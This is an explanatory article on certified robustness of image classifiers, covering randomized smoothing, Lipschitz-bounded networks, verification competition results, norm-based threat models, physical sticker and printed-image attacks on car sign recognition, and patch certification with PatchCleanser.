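The formula for r does not contain d, the number of values in the input, but d matters when the threat is measured in another norm. A change of ε to every value has an ℓ2 size of ε√d, so a smoothing certificate with ℓ2 radius r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture, with 3,072 values, the radius of 0.64 allows a change of almost three grey levels per value. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, it allows 0.4 of a level, which is less than the smallest change the picture's file format can store.

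Three papers in 2020 examined whether another kind of noise would do better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent for each value. Their proof considers a base network that decides by the sum of all the values. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so the standard deviation of the summed noise is σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every value shifts the sum by εd. This shift matches the noise once ε reaches σ/√d, so the certifiable ℓ∞ radius must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d. The ℓp norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ raise each change to a power p above 2 before adding, and the radius for these norms shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p). With noise spread evenly over a fixed range, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks faster, as 1/d.

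In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence. They proved that any noise that guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base network must have a variance that grows in proportion to d in 99% of the pixels. With Gaussian noise and pA at 0.9, certifying a radius of 8/255 on an ImageNet picture would require a σ of about 9.5, when the whole range from black to white is 1. Blum and colleagues conclude that smoothing can do little better than certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d.

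*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to noise that varies from input to input. The limit applies to certificates that use only the vote shares, as long as the smoothed classifier can distinguish distant inputs. A method that collects more information about the base network could avoid this limit, but the one the paper cites was about 100 times slower.

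Larger pictures tolerate more noise when the extra pixels only show the same object in finer detail, because the noise averages out over neighbouring pixels. This offsets some of the loss, except for details that occupy only a few pixels.

The ℓ2 radius also has an upper limit, which is about 5σ for images of any size when the noise is Gaussian with a fixed σ. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) presents this limit as shrinking with 1/√d, but the formula also contains the distance within which most of the noise falls. That distance grows as √d, so the two factors cancel. The 5σ limit is consistent with the cap of 3.8σ from 100,000 samples.

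### Networks with limited sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Smoothing imposes such a limit. As Brau and colleagues explain, Φ⁻¹ of a label's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance, whatever the base network, and the formula for r follows from this bound. One can instead build a network whose own scores have a known L. A single run then gives both the answer and an exact guarantee, without sampling.

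Suppose that an input change of ℓ2 size ε changes the list of scores by at most Lε. The margin falls fastest when the winner's score drops and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, Lε/√2 each. The margin then falls by L√2 × ε, so the label cannot change within

r = margin / (L√2).

L is a property of the whole network, so it needs calculating only once, and each new input supplies its own margin.

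For layers in sequence, L is at most the product of the layers' constants. In the two-neuron network of the previous section, the first layer stretches distances by √2, ReLU by at most 1 and the final subtraction by √2, so L is at most 2. The network outputs the margin directly, so the radius is the margin divided by L. At (0.5, 0.3), the margin of 0.3 gives a radius of 0.15, which is exactly the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. At (0.2, 0.4), the margin and radius are the same, but the nearest input with a different answer is 0.21 away. The radius is smaller than that distance because L is set by the network's steepest region, and the network is less steep here.

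In deep networks the product is usually far too high. If each of twenty layers could double a distance, it would exceed a million, even if no input change were doubled by all twenty. Designers therefore keep the constant of every layer at 1. ReLU already meets this limit. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights has a constant equal to the matrix's largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can lengthen any list of numbers. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to control it:

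- A penalty during training pushes each matrix towards being orthogonal, which means that it preserves all lengths. The result is only approximately orthogonal, so the limit is not strict.
- A fixed formula converts freely adjustable numbers into a matrix that always meets the limit. The simplest such formula divides a matrix by its largest singular value.
- Training starts from orthogonal matrices and takes only steps that keep them orthogonal. LipNeXt, a recent design with versions above a billion parameters, works this way.

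The certificate is only as good as the calculated L, and a program that underestimates it will report radii that are too large.

A network with L = 1 can still have margins close to zero, in which case its certificates are correct but cover radii too small to be useful. Training therefore penalises any margin smaller than the target radius requires. In an ordinary network, a large margin is not evidence of robustness, because multiplying every score by ten makes the margin ten times larger without changing any label.

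Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 picture. ResNet-56, an ordinary classifier with 56 layers, has a margin of 10.2 on it, but a change of ℓ2 size 0.07 reduces that margin to zero, so the network's L is at least about 100. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 on the same picture, but its certified radius is about 0.24. The comparison doesn't understate the ordinary network's robustness, because a change of size 0.07 actually succeeds against it, while the other network is guaranteed to withstand any change smaller than its certified radius. This is only one picture, though, and both distances are small. A change of size 0.24 could shift one colour value by 61 levels, or every value by about one.

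Mirman and colleagues proved that interval bounds cannot certify some simple problems up to the full radius, whatever the network. No such barrier is known for Lipschitz certificates. With two labels, the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, is a function with L = 1, and a network that computed it would certify the exact radius everywhere. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that networks with L = 1, ReLU neurons and connections that skip layers can approximate any such function on a bounded region, though this does not guarantee that training will find such a network. Cullen and colleagues observe that Lipschitz methods often certify smaller radii than smoothing and support fewer network designs.

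### Why standard attention has no finite constant

The transformer, which underlies most language models and many image classifiers, is one of the designs that cause trouble. It splits its input into tokens, each a list of numbers that represents something such as part of a word or a patch of a picture. Its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. In the standard version, the weights depend on the products of pairs of tokens.

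Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite L holds for such a layer. For example, suppose the tokens are the numbers 0, R and −R, and the weight that the first token gives to each token is proportional to the exponential of their product. The first token's products are all zero, so the three weights are equal and its output is the average, 0. If the first token rises slightly above zero, the weight on R grows and the weight on −R falls, which moves the output towards R. The output initially changes (2R² + 1)/3 times as fast as the token. This factor is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, and it has no upper bound because R can be arbitrarily large.

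Limiting the size of the tokens makes the Lipschitz constant of self-attention finite, but its value depends on the limit. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) shows that, under such a limit, the constant near a given input is at most proportional to √n for a sequence of n tokens. In two language models, BERT and GPT-2, it grew more slowly on ordinary text, roughly as the fourth root of n, but specially constructed inputs reached the √n rate, and a certificate has to allow for those inputs too.

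Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention that uses distances between tokens instead of dot products. Its Lipschitz constant is finite for tokens of any size, though their upper bound on it grows with the length of the sequence. Smoothing needs no Lipschitz constant for the base network, but it requires running the model many times, and the model is often large. As of late 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older image classifiers that apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

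## How many inputs are covered, and by how large a radius

Published tables report certified accuracy at a stated norm and radius, next to the network's ordinary accuracy on unaltered pictures. Ladner and colleagues give such a table for six image classifiers. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained them with MTL-IBP, which combines attacks with interval bounds, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network for up to 1,000 seconds per picture. All six are convolutional networks of similar design, and three are wider than the others. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 categories.

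| Data and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

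### Reading the table

The standard network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 labels 57 out of every 100 pictures correctly, and 35 of these also get a certificate. For at least 20 of the other 22, the verifier found a counterexample, which is a copy within eight grey levels of the original that the network labels differently.

64.5% of the test pictures have no correct certified answer. The share is 34.0% for the best network at 2/255 and 71.7% for the best one on TinyImageNet, although the attacker there may change each colour value by only one grey level. Certified accuracy also depends on the number of labels. A classifier that gives every picture the same label has a certified accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 at any radius, but only 0.5% on TinyImageNet.

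The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, or 4.99%. A timeout counts as no certificate, but the network may still be stable on that picture, so adding the timeouts to the certified accuracy gives an upper limit on the share of pictures for which the network is both correct and stable. For the standard network at 8/255, that share is between 35.49% and 36.83%. The ranges are wider at 2/255, from 66.04% to 72.62% for the standard network and from 60.28% to 74.61% for the wide one. The standard network is easier to certify, but the ranges overlap, so either could be more robust. Kaulen concludes that verification time is becoming a major obstacle, since a better network is of limited use if nobody can verify its guarantees in a reasonable time.

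### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers mislabel fewer than 5% of pictures. The standard network certified at 8/255 mislabels about 43%, and the one certified at 2/255 mislabels about 16%. These higher error rates apply even when no one attacks.

Part of the loss comes from requiring robustness and part from requiring a proof. Adversarial training suggests how large each part is, because it aims only at robustness. An attack alters the training pictures, and the network learns to label the altered copies correctly. Brau and colleagues report that the best network trained this way on CIFAR-10 still labels 74% of pictures correctly under attack. They do not state the norm or radius, but researchers usually measure such results at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, which would make the figure comparable with 35.49%.

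The 74% is an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. But the standard certified network cannot exceed 36.83% at that radius. For the uncertified network to be weaker, known attacks would have to have missed a successful alteration for about half the pictures they failed to break. Some earlier defences did fail that badly. Still, the uncertified network is probably more robust, and nobody can prove it. *Certified defences hurt generalisation*, a 2022 paper, also reported that certified training gave lower accuracy, robustness and fairness in its experiments than defences without proofs. It suggested that loose approximations in training were one cause.

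More training data helps both kinds of network, but further gains require increasing amounts of data or computation. The 74% network was trained on 300 million computer-generated images. According to Brau and colleagues, a fitted trend predicts a ceiling of about 90% for this approach, and reaching it would take roughly a billion times as much computation. For Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set adds about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

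### Records in the ℓ2 norm

Results for Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing appear in separate tables, mostly for the ℓ2 norm. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results for networks with L = 1. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports recent results for smoothing.

| Data | Source | ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
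|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5 | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 1 | 79% | 64% |
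| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues | 3 | 68% | 29% |

These percentages look better than the ℓ∞ ones largely because the attacker can do less. An ℓ2 radius of 0.14, which Hu and colleagues write as 36/255, lets an attacker shift one colour value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by about two thirds of a level each. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by 8 levels. On an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, even an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows only two thirds of a level per value if the change is spread evenly.

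The smoothing results use denoised smoothing. A diffusion model trained to remove noise from pictures cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it, so the classifier no longer has to recognise heavily distorted pictures. The certificate still holds because the smoothing theorem applies to any base network, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. However, the denoiser estimates some of the noise incorrectly and returns pictures slightly unlike the originals. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for noise that led to the most misleading cleaned pictures and trained the classifier on those pictures. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 from 59% to 64%.

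At that radius, smoothing certifies almost three times as many ImageNet pictures as the best Lipschitz network. But it needs 10,000 runs per picture through a denoiser with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million, and its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The Lipschitz network from Hu and colleagues has two billion parameters but needs only one run per picture, and its guarantee is deterministic. Doubling that network from one billion parameters to two raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 only from 21.1% to 22.4%.

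The computation smoothing requires also limits how many pictures researchers test. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 500 pictures from CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet, and *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) used 250 from ImageNet. With 100 pictures, a result of 64% is compatible with a true share from about 54% to 73%. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested 2,048 ImageNet pictures and report 51.6% at radius 0.5 for a pretrained denoiser and classifier. Hedayatnia and colleagues list 62% at that radius for a similar system without their extra training. The classifiers differ, so chance need not explain the whole gap, but a difference of a few points between two smoothing papers may be due to chance alone.

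Rows in such a table may also describe different networks. Hu and colleagues trained one ImageNet network for each radius, so no single network has both 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1. Hedayatnia and colleagues used noise of σ = 0.5 or 1. With 10,000 noisy copies, the largest radius the program can certify is about 3.2σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Results at radius 2 or above therefore need σ = 1, which lowers ordinary accuracy from 79% to 68%. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) argues that no single noise level does well at both small and large radii, and uses several levels. Because a buyer gets one network with one setting, they should ask for every figure at that setting.

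### How the competition chooses its problems

The table of six networks comes from VNN-COMP, a verification competition that began in 2020. Research groups propose sets of problems, and each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The regular track consists of the sets that at least half of the entrants vote for. The organisers run all the programs on rented machines of equal cost. The best program on each set gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share, so a set of 12 problems counts as much as one of 1,080.

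VNN-COMP 2026 had 30 sets with 3,618 problems in total, and it ranked thirteen programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven for 2025. A team at Stony Brook University built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94%. Ladner and colleagues list these as instances "verified", but 1,182 of them are counterexamples and only 1,982 are proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs a standard attack and then tries linear relaxation, solved 1,551. These counts measure the programs. They are no guide to how robust neural networks are, because the proposers choose many of the problems for their difficulty.

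The set of vision transformers shows how strong this selection can be. It contains two CIFAR-10 networks, one with two layers and one with three, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and it uses an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the set, attacked each test picture from 1,000 fresh starts and removed those for which an attack succeeded. It also removed the pictures that a basic form of linear relaxation could certify easily, then drew 100 of the remaining pictures for each network.

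Leaving out the easy pictures makes sense for ranking verifiers, since a problem that every verifier solves doesn't help rank them. But it removes the information needed to judge a network. Suppose two networks are each tested on 1,000 pictures. For the first, 800 are easy to certify and 100 are easy to attack. For the second, 100 are easy to certify and 800 are easy to attack. Each network has 100 pictures left, and a verifier certifies 60 of them. Both networks then score 60% on the competition set, although the verifier can certify 86% of all the pictures for the first network and only 16% for the second.

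Kaulen also selected problems from the six networks by difficulty. For each network he drew two checks that α,β-CROWN had finished within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that had timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of the 60 problems, but only 5% of the checks from which he drew them. Another set, Relusplitter, contains existing networks rewritten to be harder to verify while computing exactly the same function, so a lower score on a rewritten network does not reflect any change in its behaviour.

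### What the size of a verified network means

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its inputs are ImageNet pictures with 150,528 colour values each. The set has 18 problems, which range from changes in one randomly chosen pixel to changes across the whole picture.

The number of values that may vary matters as much as the number of parameters. If only one pixel varies, three of the 150,528 input values are uncertain. Each neuron in the first layer takes input from a small patch of the picture, so neurons whose patches don't include that pixel keep their exact values and need no limits. The uncertainty spreads in later layers, but it starts with few neurons. "We verified a property of a network with 138 million parameters" would be true whether the proof covered one pixel or the whole picture.

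Other large networks in the competition also have few varying inputs. One set of image generators includes networks with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The much smaller networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with about 13,000 parameters, also have five inputs. In the set for CIFAR-100 (a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels), every colour value of a small photograph may vary, and the networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter network is far larger, but they built it to have a known Lipschitz constant, unlike most networks in the competition.

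### From a test set to a new picture

Certified accuracy is an average over test pictures, so a figure of 35.49% does not show whether the network is stable around a particular new picture. If the picture comes from the same source as the test set, the figure estimates the chance that the network will label it correctly and the verifier will certify it. With 10,000 test pictures, the estimate is accurate to about one percentage point. It may not hold if an attacker looks for pictures outside the certified 35%, or if heavy rain on a road produces pictures unlike any in the test set.

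Each new picture needs its own certificate. A Lipschitz network provides one in a single run, smoothing takes thousands of runs, and α,β-CROWN may need more than 1,000 seconds. If a system doesn't have time to compute the certificate, it has no guarantee for that picture, whatever its test score was. Even with a certificate, the system cannot determine whether the certified label is correct. Zargarbashi and colleagues certified 70% of ImageNet pictures with full smoothing, but only 56% of all the pictures received a certificate for the correct label.

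A system might also act only on pictures that have a certificate. An attacker may already have altered the picture the system receives, but if that picture has a certified radius of r and the attacker moved it by no more than r, the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same label. The attacker can still try to remove the certificate. With smoothing and with Lipschitz networks, moving a picture by r can shrink its certified radius by up to r, so the original needs a certified radius of 2r to guarantee that the altered picture still has one of r.

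Certified accuracy at twice the attack size gives the share of test images that are sure to keep both a correct label and a certificate as large as the attack. On ImageNet, with noise of σ = 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues report certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1. Under attacks of size 0.5, the label therefore stays correct for 74% of the test images, but only 64% are sure to keep a certificate of radius 0.5 as well.

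### Guarantees that hold on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid the heavy computation of certifying every new picture by running the certificate only on a small calibration set. Later pictures get a marginal guarantee, which limits the average rate of false approvals, meaning approvals of pictures whose label an attacker has changed. The limit, α, is 5% in most of their tests.

The procedure works as follows:

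1. Collect 200 to 500 unaltered pictures that the network did not see in training. They need no labels.
2. Run the full smoothing certificate on each. Only a picture without a certificate can lead to a false approval.
3. Add noise to each picture once and record the classifier's confidence in the label that the smoothed classifier chose.
4. Set the lowest confidence threshold at which few enough of the uncertified pictures pass.
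5. For a new picture, find the label by a vote over 50 noisy copies, then approve it if the confidence on one more noisy copy exceeds the threshold.

The limit in step 4 has to be stricter than 5%, because an attacker will alter the new picture and may raise the confidence. The smoothing theorem bounds that rise, so for attacks of ℓ2 size r the limit becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ). With α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The method also adds one imaginary false approval to the count as a safety margin. With 500 pictures, at most 12 uncertified ones may pass at r = 0.14 and at most one at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75 the imaginary approval alone exceeds the limit, and the method would need about 1,200 pictures before it could approve anything.

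At r = 0.14, the method approved 49% of the ImageNet pictures with the correct label, compared with 56% for full smoothing. At r = 0.5, it approved 28%, compared with 48%, and at r = 0.75 the standard version has no result. A version that uses 20,000 noisy copies per calibration picture extends the range of radii. Another version sends every rejected picture to the full certificate. At r = 0.14, it approves slightly more pictures than full smoothing does, with an average of 829 runs instead of 2,000.

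The guarantee limits false approvals to 5% of all inputs, not 5% of approvals. If the system approves 29% of pictures, as it did at r = 0.5, about one approval in six could be false. The measured rate was much lower, at 0.26% of all inputs. The 5% limit is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. In one test at r = 0, the measured rate was 5.79%.

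The guarantee needs a calibration set from the same source as the original pictures, so the operator has to recalibrate if that source changes. It also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the noise or control which pictures arrive. The last assumption is hard to meet in security, because someone who wants to cause a crash can wait for a rare sign on which the classifier is weak. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method where users can tolerate some errors, such as when auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs deserve the full certificate.

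## Whether the certified changes include what an attacker would do

Every figure in the previous section assumes that the attacker stays inside a norm ball. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers would be limited in this way. They looked at more than fifty papers on defences and found much the same rules throughout. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may change it only up to a fixed size in some ℓp norm (the family that includes ℓ2 and ℓ∞), and succeeds if the network gives a wrong answer.

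### What attackers are free to change

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by the limits on what they can submit:

- Indistinguishable change: the attacker starts from a given input, and nobody may be able to tell the altered copy from it.
- Content-preserving change: the alteration may be obvious as long as the content survives. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers will put up with it.
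- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may submit anything that looks genuine to a person. Someone banned from a building can wear any disguise that the guards take for an ordinary face.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may submit anything that does a certain job. A spammer can write an email from scratch if it delivers the advertisement, and malware only has to run.
- Unconstrained input: a thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything at all up to its camera.

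They found plausible cases for every group except the first. Attackers often gain from being hard to notice, since they can deny the attack or repeat it for longer. But if an invisible change fails, they can use a visible one.

The stop sign, perhaps the most common example in the literature, fits the rules badly. An attacker can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every network. Wind blows signs over too, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a classifier that is less accurate on ordinary signs in exchange for resistance to tiny changes. The loss of accuracy can be large, as it was for the certified CIFAR-10 networks.

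Gilmer and colleagues call their scenarios sketches, and their failure to find a case in 2018 does not prove that none exists. Malware comes closest, because small edits suit an attacker whose file has to keep working. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that chooses which positions in a file to change and what values to put there. Even here, the limit on the attacker is that the program must run, whether or not a person could spot the change.

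### A sticker measured in ℓ2 and ℓ∞

Suppose a sticker covers 2% of a 224 × 224 colour picture and changes every colour value under it by 0.5, half the range from black to white. The sticker alters about 3,010 of the picture's 150,528 values. This change has an ℓ2 size of 0.5 × √3,010, or about 27, and an ℓ∞ size of 0.5, or about 127 grey levels.

The largest ℓ2 radius among the ImageNet results in the previous section was 3. A radius of 3 allows 36 colour values to change by 0.5 each, which covers 12 of the image's 50,176 pixels. A radius of 1 allows only four such changes, or slightly more than one pixel. Randomized smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above 3.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. Certifying a radius of 27 would therefore take noise with a standard deviation of about 7, when the range from black to white is 1.

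Certifying a larger ball would not solve the problem, even if it were possible. On a small or distant speed-limit sign, changing a 3 to an 8 can alter fewer pixels than the sticker does. A ball large enough to include the image with the sticker can therefore also include images with a different correct label, and a network that gave the same answer throughout the ball would misclassify some images in it.

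Harmless changes can also be large in these norms. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, shifting the picture one pixel to the right turns 224 pixels from white to black. A person would hardly notice, but the ℓ2 distance is about 26 and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest possible. Gilmer and colleagues use one-pixel shifts to argue that ℓp norms are a poor measure of how visible a change is.

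An attacker may also work in a different norm from the certificate's. Cullen and colleagues give a theorem for converting between them. If a certificate covers all ℓp changes up to size r_p in an input with d values, it covers all ℓq changes up to size

r_q = min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r_p,

where 1/q is zero for the ℓ∞ norm. Above that size, some ℓq changes fall outside the certified ball. When q is larger than p, the first to do so are changes spread evenly over all the values. When q is smaller than p, they are changes to a single value, which have the same size in every norm. The earlier rule for smoothing, which divides an ℓ2 radius by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius, is one case of this formula. On a 224 × 224 colour picture, it turns a radius of 1 into 1/388, which is less than one grey level. In the other direction, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.031, and a change of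 eight levels in one colour value already uses that up.

The theorem's guarantee ends at the certified radius, but an attack beyond it may still fail. Cullen and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that an attacker who switches norms can negate any certificate. The certificate still holds for changes that lie within both the certified ball and the attacker's ball.

### What attackers do in practice

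Gilmer and colleagues argued from scenarios. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for records of actual attacks. They found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which human experts then had to sort. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

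This evidence is biased towards crude attacks. A phishing page that the detector confidently accepted would not be among the 9,000, and an incident database omits attacks that nobody noticed or reported. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

What attackers change matters more for certificates than how they search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that an attacker could run much the same search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. A certificate covers every change in its ball, however the attacker found it. But a phishing page built from scratch has no original to center a ball on, so a certificate doesn't cover it.

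Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that attackers take the easiest route that works. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could query but not inspect. The teams that came first and third relied only on their knowledge of phishing, and needed 320 and 608 queries. A certificate does not make attackers' work harder if it blocks one route while an easier one stays open. Yet of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed from leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort.

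### Stickers and printed images on the road

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hiding attacks, in which stickers make a car miss a sign, on four car models from best-selling US brands. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave five pairings of car and sign. They rebuilt three attacks, including one from Eykholt and colleagues, and designed the stickers on two public networks because they had no access to the cars' own. The five pairings, three attacks and two networks made 30 combinations. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

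The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. The stickers had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two they worked on all three drives, both times against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against networks that the attacker could not inspect. The reported rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work on the cars, since an attack with a reported rate of 89.8% never worked and one with 18.9% worked every time in one of its combinations.

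Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the reason. They showed four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still acted as though the sign were there. To fool such a car, a hiding attack has to succeed every time the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes it see a nonexistent sign has to succeed only once. Suppose a car has five independent chances to detect a sign and each kind of attack works half the time. The hiding attack then succeeds on 3% of drives and the false-sign attack on 97%. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memory, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew the network.

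Memory does not explain the road results, however, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks on stop signs, and the car that the stickers fooled had it. The tests also used one kind of light and attackers who could not inspect the target, so the low success rate is not evidence that the networks are robust. Wang and colleagues did not test stickers that make a car mistake one sign for another.

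A year later, a group that included two of the same researchers tested the opposite kind of attack. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) printed images that look like advertisements or graffiti to people but that cars recognize as road signs. The images fooled the systems of two leading car brands 97% of the time. This fits the finding that such attacks need to succeed only once.

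Gilmer and colleagues call these images non-suspicious inputs. The attacker does not alter a stop sign, so a certificate for a photograph of a stop sign does not cover the attack. A certificate that did would have to cover every image that a person would not take for a sign, and nobody can write that set down.

### Certificates against stickers

Researchers can write down the set of pictures that differ from a given one only under a sticker. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) assume an attacker who knows the whole defence and places one square patch anywhere on the picture, with any content. The defender knows only an upper limit on the patch's size. Their method uses a set of masks, which are blank squares placed so that at least one of them hides the patch wherever it is:

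1. Cover the picture with each mask in turn and classify each masked copy. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each copy whose label differs from the majority and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If the copy's label never changes, return it.
3. If no copy passes step 2, return the majority label.

A picture receives a certificate if, before any attack, the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks. To see why this is enough, suppose an attacker adds a patch, and let M be a mask that hides it. With M applied, the attacked picture is identical to the original, so the classifier labels it correctly. This means the copies in step 1 cannot all agree on a wrong label. A copy with a wrong label also cannot pass step 2, because adding M hides the patch and gives the correct label. The copy under M passes step 2. So if the majority is wrong,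 step 2 returns the correct label, and the method reaches step 3 only when the majority is right.

The proof makes no assumption about the classifier, so the method works with any network. In the table, the ImageNet figures come from Xiang and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 figures come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which ran PatchCleanser for comparison. The road sign figures come from *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which applied PatchCleanser to 43 kinds of German sign.

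| Pictures | Patch, share of picture | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| Road signs, ordinary training | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| Road signs, training on masked pictures | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images by less than one percentage point, far less than norm-ball certificates do. The loss is small because the attacker controls only a small area, and a network can usually recognise a dog when part of the picture is blank.

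Road signs are harder because a small symbol in the middle often decides the meaning. With the digits hidden, signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike. Saxena and colleagues tested two ordinarily trained networks, and one received no certificate for any of 651 speed-limit signs. They then trained the networks on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's masks, especially masks near the centre. The proof still holds because only the classifier changes. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, but the paper gives no separate figure for speed-limit signs after this training.

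The road-sign test used 2,000 pictures, and the patches existed only as digital files. Saxena and colleagues designed patches to fool the best network without the defence, then used them to attack the network with the defence in place. It still labelled 85.7% of pictures correctly. An attacker who designs patches against the defence might lower accuracy further, but cannot bring it below 60.0% on these pictures.

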